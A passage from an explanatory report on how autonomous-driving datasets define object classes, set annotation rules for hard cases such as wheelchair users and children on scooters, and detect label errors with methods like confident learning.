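and the true figure lies within about two standard errors, 19 times out of 20. The nuScenes test set has about 15% of the keyframes. For a class with 10,000 boxes, that is roughly 1,500 boxes, and a measured recall of 50% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. For a class with 503 boxes it is 75 boxes, and the margin is 11 points.

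The real margins are wider because the boxes aren't independent. Annotators label each object twice a second, so a wheelchair user who stays in view for ten seconds accounts for 20 boxes, and 75 boxes could come from four people. A detector that missed one of them throughout, perhaps because a lamp post was in the way, would lose about 25 points of recall.

This noise also affects the headline figure, which is an average across classes. With wheelchairs as an eleventh class, a swing of 25 points in that class alone would move the mean by more than two points. That could change the ranking of detectors of similar quality, so a team that picked its detector by the mean would be choosing partly by luck.

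The averaging was meant to help rare classes. Fong and colleagues recall that KITTI had a separate leaderboard for each class and no overall score, and that most researchers just reported results for cars at medium difficulty. The group wanted a single score so that nobody could ignore the other classes. Developers now have to care about bicycles and trailers as much as cars. This works only for classes that the benchmark can measure with some reliability, so on this view a minimum count protects the rare classes that meet it.

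This is a good reason to keep wheelchairs out of a ranking as a separate class, but a weaker reason to leave them out altogether. A benchmark can publish a noisy result with its margin of error and leave it out of the ranking. Or the team can merge the rare class into a common one, as it did with police officers. Adding the 1,970 boxes for strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices to the 220,194 in the pedestrian class would have enlarged it by less than 1%, with no noticeable effect on the noise.

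Merging can hide a small group inside a larger class. The pedestrian class is about 95% adults and less than 1% children, and *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), which first raised this problem, points out that adults dominate the result. Wheelchair users merged into this class would be just as hard to pick out. They also sit lower and move differently from people on foot, so a planner that predicts movement by class might predict theirs badly. But the detector would at least learn to report that someone was there.

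### Counts depend on where and how a team records

The team that applies a minimum box count also chose the recordings, and that choice affects which classes meet the minimum. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit, so the same class could pass a cut-off in one city and fail it in the other.

Wilson and colleagues dealt with rare classes by looking for more examples of them. They wanted to test the detection of strollers and wheelchairs, which they say existing datasets didn't allow, so they hand-picked scenes with crowds, unusual behaviour and under-represented objects. Their annotators used 30 classes, and the benchmark evaluates detection on the 26 that have at least 6,000 boxes each.

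Argoverse 2 has labels ten times a second and nuScenes has them twice a second, so the Argoverse 2 cut-off of 6,000 boxes equals ten minutes of one object in view, while the nuScenes cut-off of 10,000 equals 83 minutes. If Caesar and colleagues had used the ten-minute standard, children, debris and bendy buses would each have qualified for a class of their own. Strollers would have fallen just short at nine minutes. Wheelchairs had only about four minutes, so including wheelchair users as a separate class would have required different recordings, or more of them.

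Hand-picked scenes don't have the same mix of objects as an ordinary drive. An engineer can't use a false alarm rate measured on crowded, unusual scenes to estimate how often the car will brake for nothing on a quiet road. nuScenes has the same drawback, because its team also chose scenes for being interesting, selecting 5.5 hours from 14.8 hours of driving.

### Keeping fine classes without punishing every confusion

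If children and adults are merged into one class, confusing them doesn't count as an error, whereas with separate classes, a child reported as an adult counts as an error in both. Ma and colleagues propose an intermediate approach based on the nuScenes hierarchy, in which "child" and "adult" are kinds of pedestrian and every pedestrian is a kind of object.

They calculate average precision for each class at three levels of strictness. Suppose a detector reports a child:

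- At distance 0, the report is correct only if it matches a child. Anything else is a false positive, as in the ordinary score.
- At distance 1, a report that lands on a close relative in the hierarchy, such as an adult, is ignored, with neither credit nor penalty.
- At distance 2, a report that lands on any labelled object is ignored, even if the object is a car. Only reports of a child where nothing has a label are false positives.

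The adapted KITTI code likewise does not penalise a detector for reporting a van as a car. Ma and colleagues base their measure on an explicit safety judgement. They argue that it is better to detect a child and call it an adult than to miss the child, and that calling a child an adult is less serious than calling it a car. This judgement is a value specification in the sense used above, and because it is written into the metric, a critic can change it without changing the labels.

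A detector can also be trained with the class hierarchy, so that it learns up to three correct labels for each object, such as child, pedestrian and object. The many examples of adults then help it learn the general pedestrian class, while the few examples of children teach it to tell children from adults. Detectors that do well on common classes still do much worse on rare ones, but engineers no longer have to choose between one broad class and several narrow ones.

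### How other lists treat the same people and objects

The next table compares how six datasets label five kinds of road user or obstacle. "Own class" means that annotators can record that kind separately. The Waymo entries cover bounding boxes unless they mention pixels.

| Dataset | Wheelchair users | E-scooter riders | Animals | People directing traffic | Unknown obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
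| nuScenes | own class, void | personal mobility, void | own class, void | police officer, scored as pedestrian | debris, void |
| Waymo | no own class | no own class | pixel classes for ground animals and birds | no own class | pixel classes "dynamic" and "static" |
| Argoverse 2 | own class, scored | own class, scored | dogs scored | own class, "official signaler" | no general class |
| Cityscapes | rider | rider | void | person | void |
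| Zenseact | type of vulnerable vehicle | type of vulnerable vehicle | own class | pedestrian | debris on the road |
| Mixed Signals | no own class | personal mobility, scored as bike | no class | pedestrian | no label |

Class lists serve wheelchair users best when they divide people by how they move. Cordts and colleagues label people who mainly rely on their legs as "person" and people who rely on a device as "rider", which includes cyclists, skateboarders, horse riders and wheelchair users. The benchmark scores both classes, so it doesn't exclude anyone for using an unusual device. But a wheelchair user and a motorcyclist get the same label, and only the label for the machine could distinguish them. The machine classes include bicycles and motorcycles but not wheelchairs.

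Cityscapes also labels a baby as a person but the buggy as void, along with luggage, chairs and animals. A model can therefore get a perfect Cityscapes score without recognizing an empty buggy that has rolled into the road.

The Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded largely in Europe, handles odd cases differently. Its annotators first choose a broad class, such as vehicle or vulnerable vehicle, and then a type within it. Vulnerable vehicles include bicycles, motorcycles, wheelchairs, strollers and personal transporters. Both broad classes also have the types "other" and "inconclusive", so an annotator who can't identify an unfamiliar three-wheeler can still record it as a vulnerable vehicle.

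Unlike Caesar and colleagues, who leave classes out, Luo and colleagues merge them. *Mixed Signals* has ten annotated classes but scores three: vehicle, bike and pedestrian. Electric scooters and hoverboards go into "bike" with bicycles and motorcycles, so their riders count towards the score. Luo and colleagues contrast this with V2X-Real, another dataset for cars that share sensor data. Its annotators labelled scooters, motorcycles and bicycles, but pedestrians are the only vulnerable road users its benchmark scores. Merging only helps kinds of object that were annotated, though, and the ten classes in *Mixed Signals* include none for wheelchairs or animals. The instructions also tell annotators not to label cones or unclear objects.

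People directing traffic count as pedestrians on most of these lists, although a driver must follow their signals even against a green light. The nuScenes class for police officers doesn't quite capture this role, because it is based on occupation. It includes officers who aren't directing traffic and leaves out a construction worker holding a stop sign.

The largest differences are between Waymo's own class lists. Waymo has box classes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Its pixel labels, which cover 100,000 camera images, distinguish cars, buses, trucks, trailers, cyclists and motorcyclists. They also include animals, which have no box class, and the objects that pedestrians carry or pull along.

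### Whether a standard settles the list

An industry standard could in principle require every dataset to have certain classes. The closest candidate is OpenLABEL, a standard for labelling driving data published by ASAM (2021), which sets technical standards for the car industry. Version 1.0.0, released in November 2021, is still current.

ASAM says that organizations categorize the objects around a car in widely different ways, which makes data harder to share, labels more prone to error, and old labels obsolete as needs change. It also warns that vehicles from different companies could cause casualties in complex situations because they use different descriptions of their surroundings.

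ASAM's OpenLABEL standardizes how people write labels down but leaves the choice of classes to them. It specifies a file format, the coordinate systems, and ways to record boxes, pixels, actions and relations between objects. The concept paper that ASAM published before the standard describes a label file as pairs of keys and values, such as the key "type" and the value "Van". The format fixes the permitted keys and the form of the values, but in most cases leaves their meaning to the annotator. For example, one annotator may write "Person" where another writes "Pedestrian". Every object must have a type, but annotators may leave it empty.

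A team can give a value a definite meaning by linking it to an outside ontology, a published set of definitions. ASAM wants labels to fit each company's existing taxonomy, so the company chooses which ontology to link to. A file can follow the standard whether it labels wheelchair users as pedestrians or leaves them out.

OpenLABEL does provide a vocabulary for scenarios. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, it includes an ontology of tags that teams use to find and organize recordings and simulations for testing. These tags describe whole situations and don't determine which objects annotators must mark.

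A company building lorries for motorways needs different classes from one building taxis for city centres, so a compulsory list would fit one of them badly. A standard could still set a minimum, such as requiring some kind of label for every person in the road, and leave everything else to the company, but OpenLABEL doesn't do this.

### Lists in use in 2025 and 2026

The old class lists remain in use. In their 2025 review, Fong and colleagues call nuScenes the standard benchmark for many driving tasks, and its website still hosts challenges for detection and tracking. Ma and colleagues have updated their paper to compare detectors from 2026 on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. The separate nuScenes benchmark for labelling lidar points also merges and leaves out classes, reducing up to 32 annotated classes to 16.

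The Cityscapes class list is ten years old and has spread to other datasets. Annotators used 30 classes, and the benchmark scores 19 of them. *Scene-Centric Unsupervised Video Panoptic Segmentation* (2026) uses Cityscapes and KITTI-STEP, a video dataset with the same 19 classes. KITTI-STEP's labels separate individual objects only for people and cars, so two cyclists side by side are labeled as a single "rider" region. For the Waymo recordings, the researchers removed objects that averaged less than 400 pixels in size, regardless of class.

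Waymo's 28 pixel classes are also in current use. *Hard-Region Supervision* (2026) describes a model that reached first place on Waymo's leaderboard for this task. It identifies ten of the classes as rare, including bicycles, cyclists, motorcyclists, ground animals, construction cones and objects that pedestrians drag. Waymo kept all ten on the list, although they have far fewer pixels than the other 18.

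Mixed Signals is too new to have much of a track record. Zenseact's dataset has been public since 2023 and has detailed types for wheelchairs, strollers and scooters. But Fong and colleagues count no benchmarks for it, so researchers have no leaderboard where those distinctions affect a score.

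## Rules for hard cases

Annotators can't label many objects from class names alone. "Pedestrian" and "bicycle", for example, leave it unclear how to label someone pushing a bicycle or a child asleep in a pushchair. Guideline writers add hard-case rules to settle what the class definitions leave open. Most of these rules cover either geometry (where a box ends) or identity (what counts as one object and which class it belongs to). A few require annotators to judge danger, such as whether a car could safely drive over something.

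Several teams have published their rules. Luo and colleagues printed the whole form they gave the Mixed Signals annotators, and Caesar and colleagues released the nuScenes instructions, hoping the industry would standardize on them. Waymo's rules for pedestrians are on GitHub. Two papers on software that labels images by following written guidelines, *CorrMem* (2026) and *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), both reprint the Waymo rules, and their wording matches.

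### Where the box ends

Under the Mixed Signals form, annotators include a car's side mirrors in its box but leave out small parts such as antennas. Kognic's example of a guideline clause excludes the mirrors. If a car is 1.8 metres wide without mirrors and each mirror adds 20 centimetres, the box with mirrors is 2.2 metres wide, and the two boxes overlap by 1.8/2.2, or 82%. That is above KITTI's 70% threshold for cars, so the benchmark would accept either box. But if the boxes left out the mirrors, a planner steering between two parked cars would receive a gap 40 centimetres wider.

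Labeling rules also differ on whether a box covers the whole object or only the visible part. Luo and colleagues asked for the realistic size, which annotators can work out from lidar points elsewhere in the recording. Waymo's *Perception* page describes camera image boxes that cover only the visible parts. A van half hidden by a bus therefore gets a full-sized box under the first rule and a box around its visible half under the second. For nuScenes objects beyond the lidar's range, Fong and colleagues took the width from the camera and the distance from the radar. They usually couldn't observe the length, so they relied on typical sizes for that type of vehicle. In those cases, the length of the box depends partly on what the annotator thinks the object is.

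A class can go unlabeled because of a question about geometry. Every cuboid needs a heading, but a traffic cone has no front. Fong and colleagues defined the front of a cone or barrier as the longer side that faces the main road. In the Mixed Signals form, the answer to the same question is "Do Not Label Faceless Categories". A driver needs to know where cones are because they can close a lane, but their heading hardly matters.

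### One object or two

*Mixed Signals*, by Luo and colleagues, uses one box for a bicycle and anyone riding it. In *D²-City* (2019), a collection of dashcam videos from China, the bicycle's box covers only the machine. Each person on it gets a separate "person" box, and a shared group number links the boxes. A parent carrying a child on a bicycle is therefore one object in *Mixed Signals* and three in *D²-City*. Engineers can use the group number to combine the three boxes, but they can't split the single one. Separate boxes take more labour to draw, and an engineer who ignores the group number will train the model to treat motorcyclists as the same class as people on foot.

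The sensor can limit whether a dataset labels riders separately from their vehicles. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), which labels individual lidar points, mostly follows the class definitions of Cityscapes and another image dataset, but it drops the separate rider class because a single lidar scan has too few points to distinguish the rider from the vehicle. There is less reason to combine people in camera datasets. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes an image from the Tsinghua-Daimler cyclist dataset in which a rider and her passenger are labeled as a single cyclist, and warns that such labels may confuse a model about what cyclists look like.

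Guidelines are more consistent about someone pushing a bicycle. *InfraParis* (2023), a dataset with pixel labels, puts this person in its "person" class, along with anyone standing with both legs on the same side of a bicycle. Its "rider" class is for people using a device to travel. In *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of images from cameras on bicycles and e-scooters, annotators label someone pushing a bicycle as two objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle. But its only class for a bicycle without a rider is "stationary bicycle", even though a pushed bicycle is moving. MicroVision also counts a person as a cyclist while they are getting on, when InfraParis may still count them as a person on foot. The Mixed Signals form has no clause about pushed bicycles.

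Waymo's annotators draw one box around an adult carrying a small child, but separate boxes around an adult pushing a pushchair and the child in it. Luo and colleagues asked for one box around both the adult and the pushchair. A pushchair often enters the road ahead of the adult, so a separate box gives the planner a more precise position for the child. Waymo's box for a pedestrian also includes small objects the pedestrian is holding, such as an umbrella or a sign, if they are under two metres long. This rule excludes a three-metre ladder, although a car could hit it.

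People inside vehicles usually get no label of their own, but Waymo's annotators label anyone standing on top of a car or on the flatbed of a truck as a pedestrian. Under the Mixed Signals rule, a person on a flatbed is part of the truck. In InfraParis, the driver of an open-top car is a "rider", the same class as cyclists. Of these rules, only Waymo's gives a separate label to someone who could fall off a flatbed into the road.

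The nuScenes annotators mark each bicycle rack as a single object, and Caesar and colleagues deleted the lidar points inside the racks' boxes before training PointPillars. If someone is standing inside a box to unlock a bicycle, this also deletes the points on that person.

### Too small, too hidden or too uncertain

Guideline writers also have to decide when an object is too faint to label. Their thresholds differ in size and in what they measure:

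| Dataset | Rule |
|---|---|
| nuScenes | at least one lidar or radar point |
| Mixed Signals | at least ten lidar points |
| D²-City | more than 25 pixels |
| Tsinghua-Daimler, training set | more than 60 pixels, less than 10% hidden or cut off, no motion blur |
| Waymo, pedestrians | at least partly visible and recognizable as a pedestrian |

A minimum number of lidar points is also a distance limit, and the limit is shorter for small people. A lidar sends out beams at roughly fixed angles, so the number of points on an object is approximately

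$$n = \frac{kA}{d^2}$$

where *A* is the area facing the sensor, *d* is the distance and *k* depends on the lidar. With a minimum of *n*_min points, annotators stop labelling at

$$d_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{kA}{n_{\min}}}$$

Raising the minimum from one point to ten divides the maximum labelling distance by about 3.2. A child with half an adult's area falls below the minimum at 71% of the adult's distance. If annotators label adults up to 60 metres away, they label the child only up to about 42 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the difference in 1.3 seconds. The rule therefore gives a model less training in spotting children early, even though it doesn't mention them.

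Minimums are still well justified, because a person represented by two lidar points looks much like a post, and labelling such objects would add a lot of guesswork to the training data. Fong and colleagues describe a different problem with the nuScenes rule. Lidar or radar sometimes picks up an object that no camera can see, and the benchmark penalizes camera-only detectors for missing it.

Engineers can add their own thresholds. When Caesar and colleagues trained OFT, a camera-only detector, they removed objects more than 50 metres away or less than 40% visible. The Tsinghua-Daimler limits are stricter. They leave clean examples of cyclists for training but exclude a cyclist emerging from behind a parked van, whom a driver would particularly want to notice.

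Annotators also need a rule for objects they can't identify. Waymo's annotators leave an object unlabelled if the camera image doesn't show whether it is a pedestrian. Suppose they can't identify 100 dark shapes beside the road, and 30 of them are people. None of the shapes gets a label, so the confidence that best fits the labels is zero, although the true proportion of people is 30%. If perception reported 30%, a planner with the 1% braking threshold from the pram example would brake for any of these shapes in its path.

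Labelling all 100 shapes as pedestrians would also be wrong, since it would train the model to predict "pedestrian" with high confidence for objects that are usually something else. A class for uncertain objects avoids both mistakes. The SemanticKITTI annotators had a fallback class for ambiguous cases. The Mixed Signals form has contradictory instructions, with one row telling annotators not to label unclear objects and another telling them to use an "unsure" category, which isn't in the form's list of categories.

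Some rules exclude places instead of objects. A Waymo scene may include a "No Label Zone", such as the opposite side of a highway, and users of Waymo's scoring code must specify which detections overlap the zone. This saves labelling traffic that rarely affects the car, but it leaves a model with no labelled examples of a vehicle on the far side until that vehicle crosses over.

### Clauses that judge danger

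Two nuScenes clauses require annotators to judge danger directly. Annotators label an object on the road as debris if a car could not safely drive over it. They include a crane's arm in the bounding box only if the arm interferes with traffic.

How the debris clause applies depends on the car. The nuScenes team recorded with small electric Renault Zoes, and a branch that could damage the underside of a Zoe might pass harmlessly beneath a lorry. The object's material also matters, but an empty cardboard box and a box full of tools can look the same in lidar data. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments, people labelled differently when judging than when describing, which is another reason to expect uneven results.

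The clause also makes annotators, rather than the planner, decide what is safe to drive over. Objects they consider safe become background, so an engineer who later wants a more cautious limit for a lower or faster car needs new labels. Annotators could instead box everything above a certain height, say ten centimetres, and leave the decision to the planner, but that would mean many more boxes, many of them around litter. The annotators' judgement has less effect in nuScenes than it could, because the detection benchmark doesn't score debris.

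The crane clause solves a problem with cuboids. A crane's arm can extend across a road high above the traffic, and a box that included the arm would also fill the space beneath it, so a planner would treat an open road as blocked. Leaving the arm out makes sense until it comes down. But Fong and colleagues checked that an object's size stays the same for its whole track, so if an arm swings into a lane halfway through a 20-second scene, no single size can be right both before and after.

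Annotators can also record facts that affect danger without judging the danger. *CAR* (2021), which adds attributes to objects in Cityscapes images, records whether a pedestrian is wearing headphones and whether they are carrying anything. A pedestrian with headphones may not hear a car, and one with a heavy load may find it harder to move out of the way. Engineers can then decide how much more cautiously the planner should respond to each attribute.

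### A child on a kick scooter

A child on a kick scooter fits several classes at once. The table compares five guidelines.

| Guideline | Label | Records that it is a child? | Records the scooter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | pedestrian, in one box with the scooter | no | no |
| nuScenes | personal mobility, void | no | yes |
| Mixed Signals | motorcycle or personal mobility, both scored as bike | no | yes |
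| InfraParis | rider | no | as some kind of device |
| CAR | pedestrian, with attributes | yes | yes |

Waymo's clause is the most specific. It labels riders of kick scooters (including electric ones), Segways and skateboards as pedestrians. The child therefore counts in the score, but gets the same label as an adult standing still.

In nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues list "child" and "personal mobility" as separate kinds of pedestrian, and an annotator can choose only one. The score therefore includes a child walking along the pavement but excludes the same child on a scooter.

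The Mixed Signals paper puts electric scooters under personal mobility and "scooters and mopeds" under motorcycles, but the annotators' form lists scooters under motorcycles and moves mopeds to personal mobility. The difference doesn't affect scoring for this child, because the benchmark first merges both classes into "bike". Anyone who trained a model on the ten original classes would have to deal with the inconsistency.

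InfraParis puts scooter users in its rider class, along with motorcyclists and wheelchair users. But its "person" class explicitly includes toddlers, so both definitions fit a toddler on a scooter. CAR labels the child as a pedestrian, with the age "child", the activity "riding" and another attribute for using a vehicle. It labels the scooter separately, as a small vehicle with a rider. MicroVision has a class for riders of electric scooters, but none of its five classes clearly fits a child on a scooter without a motor.

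These labels can affect driving if a planner predicts movement from an object's class. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles average 4. If the child is travelling at 2.5 metres per second, they will cover 5 metres in two seconds, but a planner using the pedestrian average would predict 2.6 metres, and one using the bicycle average would predict 8. Measuring the child's speed soon corrects the prediction, so the class matters most just after detection.

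The differences also make it hard to apply test results from one dataset to another. A detector trained on Waymo's labels would correctly report this child as a pedestrian, but the Mixed Signals benchmark would count the same output as a false positive for pedestrians and a missed bike.

### Who writes the rules

In Kognic's software, only project managers, developers and administrators can create or edit instructions. Scale AI wrote the instructions for nuScenes. The Mixed Signals form has one column for the customer's answers and another for the supplier's defaults, which apply where the customer gives no answer. Most of Luo and colleagues' answers match the defaults, so the supplier's defaults determined much of the geometry. The form's table for edge cases is almost empty.

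Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, studied how companies write such rules. "RE" stands for requirements engineering, which means specifying what a software system must do. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they held 19 interviews with 20 participants from six companies and four research organisations. The companies included a carmaker, suppliers of driving software and a data annotation firm, all in Europe. Most interviews lasted two hours.

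Saeeda and colleagues report that companies usually write the rules with annotators and technical experts, keep numbered versions, and revise them as problems come up. They also turn broad legal requirements or customer goals into specific instructions. But some participants described a less orderly process. A researcher at a supplier called it "mostly an ad hoc" process that develops during data collection. Another participant described adding a new property partway through a project and sending finished batches back for correction. A third couldn't trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem.

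Gaps in the rules for hard cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One example from Saeeda and colleagues is whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Hard cases are rare and depend on context, so teams often discover them only when an annotator gets stuck. The team then revises the rule, and labels made before the change may not match those made after it.

Published definitions can leave doubt about whether a worker counts as a pedestrian. Mixed Signals defines pedestrians as people "traveling on foot", which doesn't obviously describe a worker standing in a trench. MicroVision's definition covers people who are walking or sitting, so read literally it excludes a worker who is standing. Annotators would probably label the worker anyway, because they can guess the definition's purpose. InfraParis avoids the problem by including people who are standing, and nuScenes gives construction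 workers their own class, which its benchmark then merges into pedestrians.

Hard cases are more difficult to label when annotators don't know what the labels are for. A machine learning expert in the study said, "Annotators sometimes do not understand why they are labelling certain things." An annotator who has only been told to label pedestrians may leave out the worker in the trench, but one who knows that the label will train a car to brake for people has a reason to include the worker. This evidence is second-hand, because the participants were mainly engineers, researchers and quality specialists. The study also didn't measure how often annotators misunderstood a task or how this affected a model.

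### The case for short rules

Several practitioners in the study thought that writing longer guidelines couldn't close these gaps. A data scientist said that guidelines can't be very concise and also cover every detail. A quality expert with 18 years' experience found that trying to define hard cases only uncovers more exceptions, and added that the images themselves are ambiguous.

Long guidelines also cause mistakes. A perception expert said that more complexity leads to more inaccuracies "even with perfect data". Participants described annotation as low-paid work with high turnover, so companies keep having to train new people who aren't specialists. Under deadline pressure, some annotators skip hard cases to meet their quotas, and one company cut its manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%. Annotators may therefore produce better labels with a short guideline they can remember than with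 a long one they don't have time to consult.

Another clause is worth adding to a labeling guideline only if it prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose a clause would correct the label on one object in 10,000, but having to remember it would make annotators mislabel two other objects in 10,000. Adding it would increase the total number of errors. By this measure, the best guideline leaves many rare cases unsettled.

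But counting errors gives each one the same weight. If the clause restores the label for a person in the road, it may well be worth adding even if the two new errors confuse parked vans with parked cars. Some participants therefore wanted teams to write rules first for the errors that would pose an unacceptable safety risk. This answers part of the practitioners' objection, since a short guideline can still use its few clauses for the cases where a mistake could hurt someone.

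Covering every case is difficult, but that also doesn't excuse contradictions. The Mixed Signals documents put mopeds in two different classes, a mistake that a careful reader would have caught before labelling began.

For cases the rules don't cover, participants recommended letting annotators ask a specialist, recording the answer, and noting which version of the rules each batch of labels followed. Explaining a label's purpose would also help, but it leaves more to annotators' judgment, and two people who understand the purpose may still label the same case differently. Saeeda and colleagues therefore also recommend calibration sessions, in which annotators compare their answers, and regular checks of how well they agree.

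## Label errors and faulty categories

Engineers use the phrase "bad labels" for three different problems. A label error is a label that does not follow the guideline. Annotator disagreement occurs when competent annotators following the same guideline label the same object differently. A faulty category is a class or rule that annotators apply correctly but whose boundaries are wrong for safe driving.

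### One wheelchair user, three problems

Suppose a nuScenes annotator labels a wheelchair user "bicycle". The guideline has a wheelchair class, so this is a label error. A reviewer can correct it by checking the guideline, without knowing what the label is for.

Annotators are more likely to disagree when the class list, like the one for Mixed Signals, has no wheelchair class. One annotator might label a wheelchair user "pedestrian", although the definition requires travelling on foot. Another might choose "personal mobility", the class for electric scooters and hoverboards. Neither has broken a rule, and the guideline gives a reviewer no basis for preferring either label, so the project needs a new hard-case rule.

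Suppose every nuScenes annotator chooses "wheelchair". The labels are correct and consistent, but the benchmark treats the class as void, so a detector that misses the person loses no points. Fixing this requires changing how the benchmark maps labels to classes, which more careful annotation can't do. The change has to be justified by an argument about driving, because the annotation guideline doesn't determine which classes should be scored.

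Correcting a label error can make a benchmark worse. If the annotator had mistakenly labelled the wheelchair user "adult", the benchmark would have scored the person as a pedestrian. Correcting the label to "wheelchair" would remove the person from the score.

Whether a label is wrong depends on the dataset's classes. *AutoVDC* (2025), a study of automated label checking, found 39 erroneous annotations in KITTI's test set. One of its examples is a van labelled "car", which is an error because KITTI has a separate class for vans. Waymo's dataset puts cars and vans in a single "vehicle" class, so mistaking one for the other would not cause a label error there.

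### The noise matrix

Researchers who study label errors usually describe them with a matrix of probabilities:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{recorded class } j \mid \text{true class } i)$$

Here is an invented example for three classes:

| True class | Recorded as car | Recorded as truck | Recorded as bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Bus | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

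Each row adds up to 1, and a dataset without errors would have ones on the diagonal. If 80% of the objects are cars, 15% trucks and 5% buses, the share of wrong labels is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 3.4%.

*Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) distinguishes symmetric noise, where a label is equally likely to change to any other class, from asymmetric noise, where it tends to change to a similar class. Asymmetric noise is closer to how people make mistakes, such as when an annotator records a truck as a bus. The study also notes that symmetric noise of 2 or 5% does little harm to a model. One reason is that random errors partly cancel out. If 5% of truck labels are wrong at random, a model still fits the labels best by giving "truck" 95% confidence.

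The matrix gives every truck the same chance of a wrong label, although annotators are more likely to misjudge a distant truck in the rain than one right beside the car.

### Confident learning, step by step

Nobody knows the true classes in advance, so researchers have to estimate the matrix from the flawed labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 objects, 9,000 labelled "car" and 1,000 labelled "truck".

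1. **Predict.** Engineers split the data into four parts, train a model on three and use it to predict the fourth. They rotate the parts until every object has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for trucks is the average confidence in "truck" over all objects labelled "truck", and likewise for cars. Say these averages are 0.6 and 0.9.
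3. **Count the confident cases.** If an object labelled "truck" gets 5% for truck and 95% for car, it passes the car threshold and counts as a probable car. If it gets 35% and 65%, it passes neither threshold and isn't counted. Simply taking the likelier class would have made it a car too, even though this model is habitually more confident about cars.
4. **Scale up the counts.** Suppose that of the 1,000 truck labels, 720 objects count as trucks, 80 as cars and 200 as neither. Scaling 720 and 80 up to a total of 1,000 gives 900 and 100, so an estimated 100 cars carry truck labels, or 1% of the dataset.
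5. **Remove and retrain.** Engineers remove the suspect objects and train a new model on the rest. They give extra weight to classes whose members often had the wrong label, to make up for the missing examples.

To test the method, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A standard network trained on these labels reached 78.4% accuracy. After confident learning removed the suspect images, accuracy rose to 91.1%. The method found 86% of the changed labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

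A flag shows that a model and a label conflict, which can happen for several reasons. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 errors found by confident learning don't match those people recognize. Engineers who want to know where annotators disagree therefore have to ask several annotators.

### Audits of test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. They showed each flagged example to five online workers, who said whether they saw the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. They counted the original label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

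The workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged examples were mislabelled. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the unflagged examples. Correcting the labels didn't change how the models ranked. But larger models reproduced the systematic errors more closely, and on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a smaller model would have overtaken a larger one if the share of mislabelled images had risen by 6%.

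The 2,916 "label errors" in ImageNet's validation set fall into four groups. In 1,428 cases, a majority of workers chose the model's suggested label, which provided a correction. In 597 cases, a majority said that both the original label and the suggestion applied, in 293 that neither did, and in 598 there was no majority. About half of the errors therefore had no agreed correction, and some of these look more like disagreement between workers or overlap between classes.

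None of the ten datasets contains driving data, where the most common problem is missing boxes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled KITTI, Cityscapes and two general image collections for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Three annotators in turn marked every object of a given class with a point, two drew or checked each box, and at least 11 voted on its class. In KITTI, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Compared with the new labels, the old ones had 22,710 missing boxes, 7,167 badly placed boxes and only 1,026 wrong classes. Experts who checked 600 images found that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones still missed 11.6%.

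Most of the boxes that Penquitt and colleagues counted as missing from KITTI reflect a rule that the original annotators followed, so they aren't label errors in the sense used here. The KITTI team had marked some regions "don't care", and the count included objects inside them. In the larger of the two KITTI splits, leaving those regions out reduces the missing boxes by 72%, from 17,371 to 4,933. Across the whole dataset, only 961 missing objects were at least 40 pixels high and had the support of at least 80% of the voters.

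### Finding objects that nobody labelled

Confident learning checks existing labels, so it can't find an object that has no label. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding such objects in driving data. Engineers run a detector over a recording, link its boxes from frame to frame into tracks, and discard every track that overlaps a human label. The remaining tracks are either mistakes by the detector or objects that the annotators missed.

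To tell these apart, the software learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are typical of each class. If a possible truck's box volumes in two frames have likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and its speed has a likelihood of 0.21, its score is the average of the logarithms of these three likelihoods, −1.17. A track whose box kept changing size would score lower. Human auditors then check the highest-scoring tracks.

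Kang and colleagues applied the method to a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft and to recordings from their own research organization. Commercial suppliers had labelled and checked both. The researchers found objects missing from the labels in 32 of 46 Lyft scenes. They searched one 15-second scene of their own by hand and found 24 missing tracks. The software had ranked 18 of these among its top ten candidates for each class. In another scene, the software found a motorcycle close to the car that was visible for less than a second and that an internal audit had also missed.

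Later results suggest that finding real errors is still hard. Penquitt and colleagues tested three specialized methods on the errors they had found, and a simple baseline beat all of them. The baseline takes the detections that match no label and sorts them by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on KITTI, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its flags were real errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) found that software reliably detects wrong classes but not shifted boxes, and that most flags are false alarms when errors are rare.

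*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate, and that careless relabelling may add more errors than it removes.

### How much damage errors do

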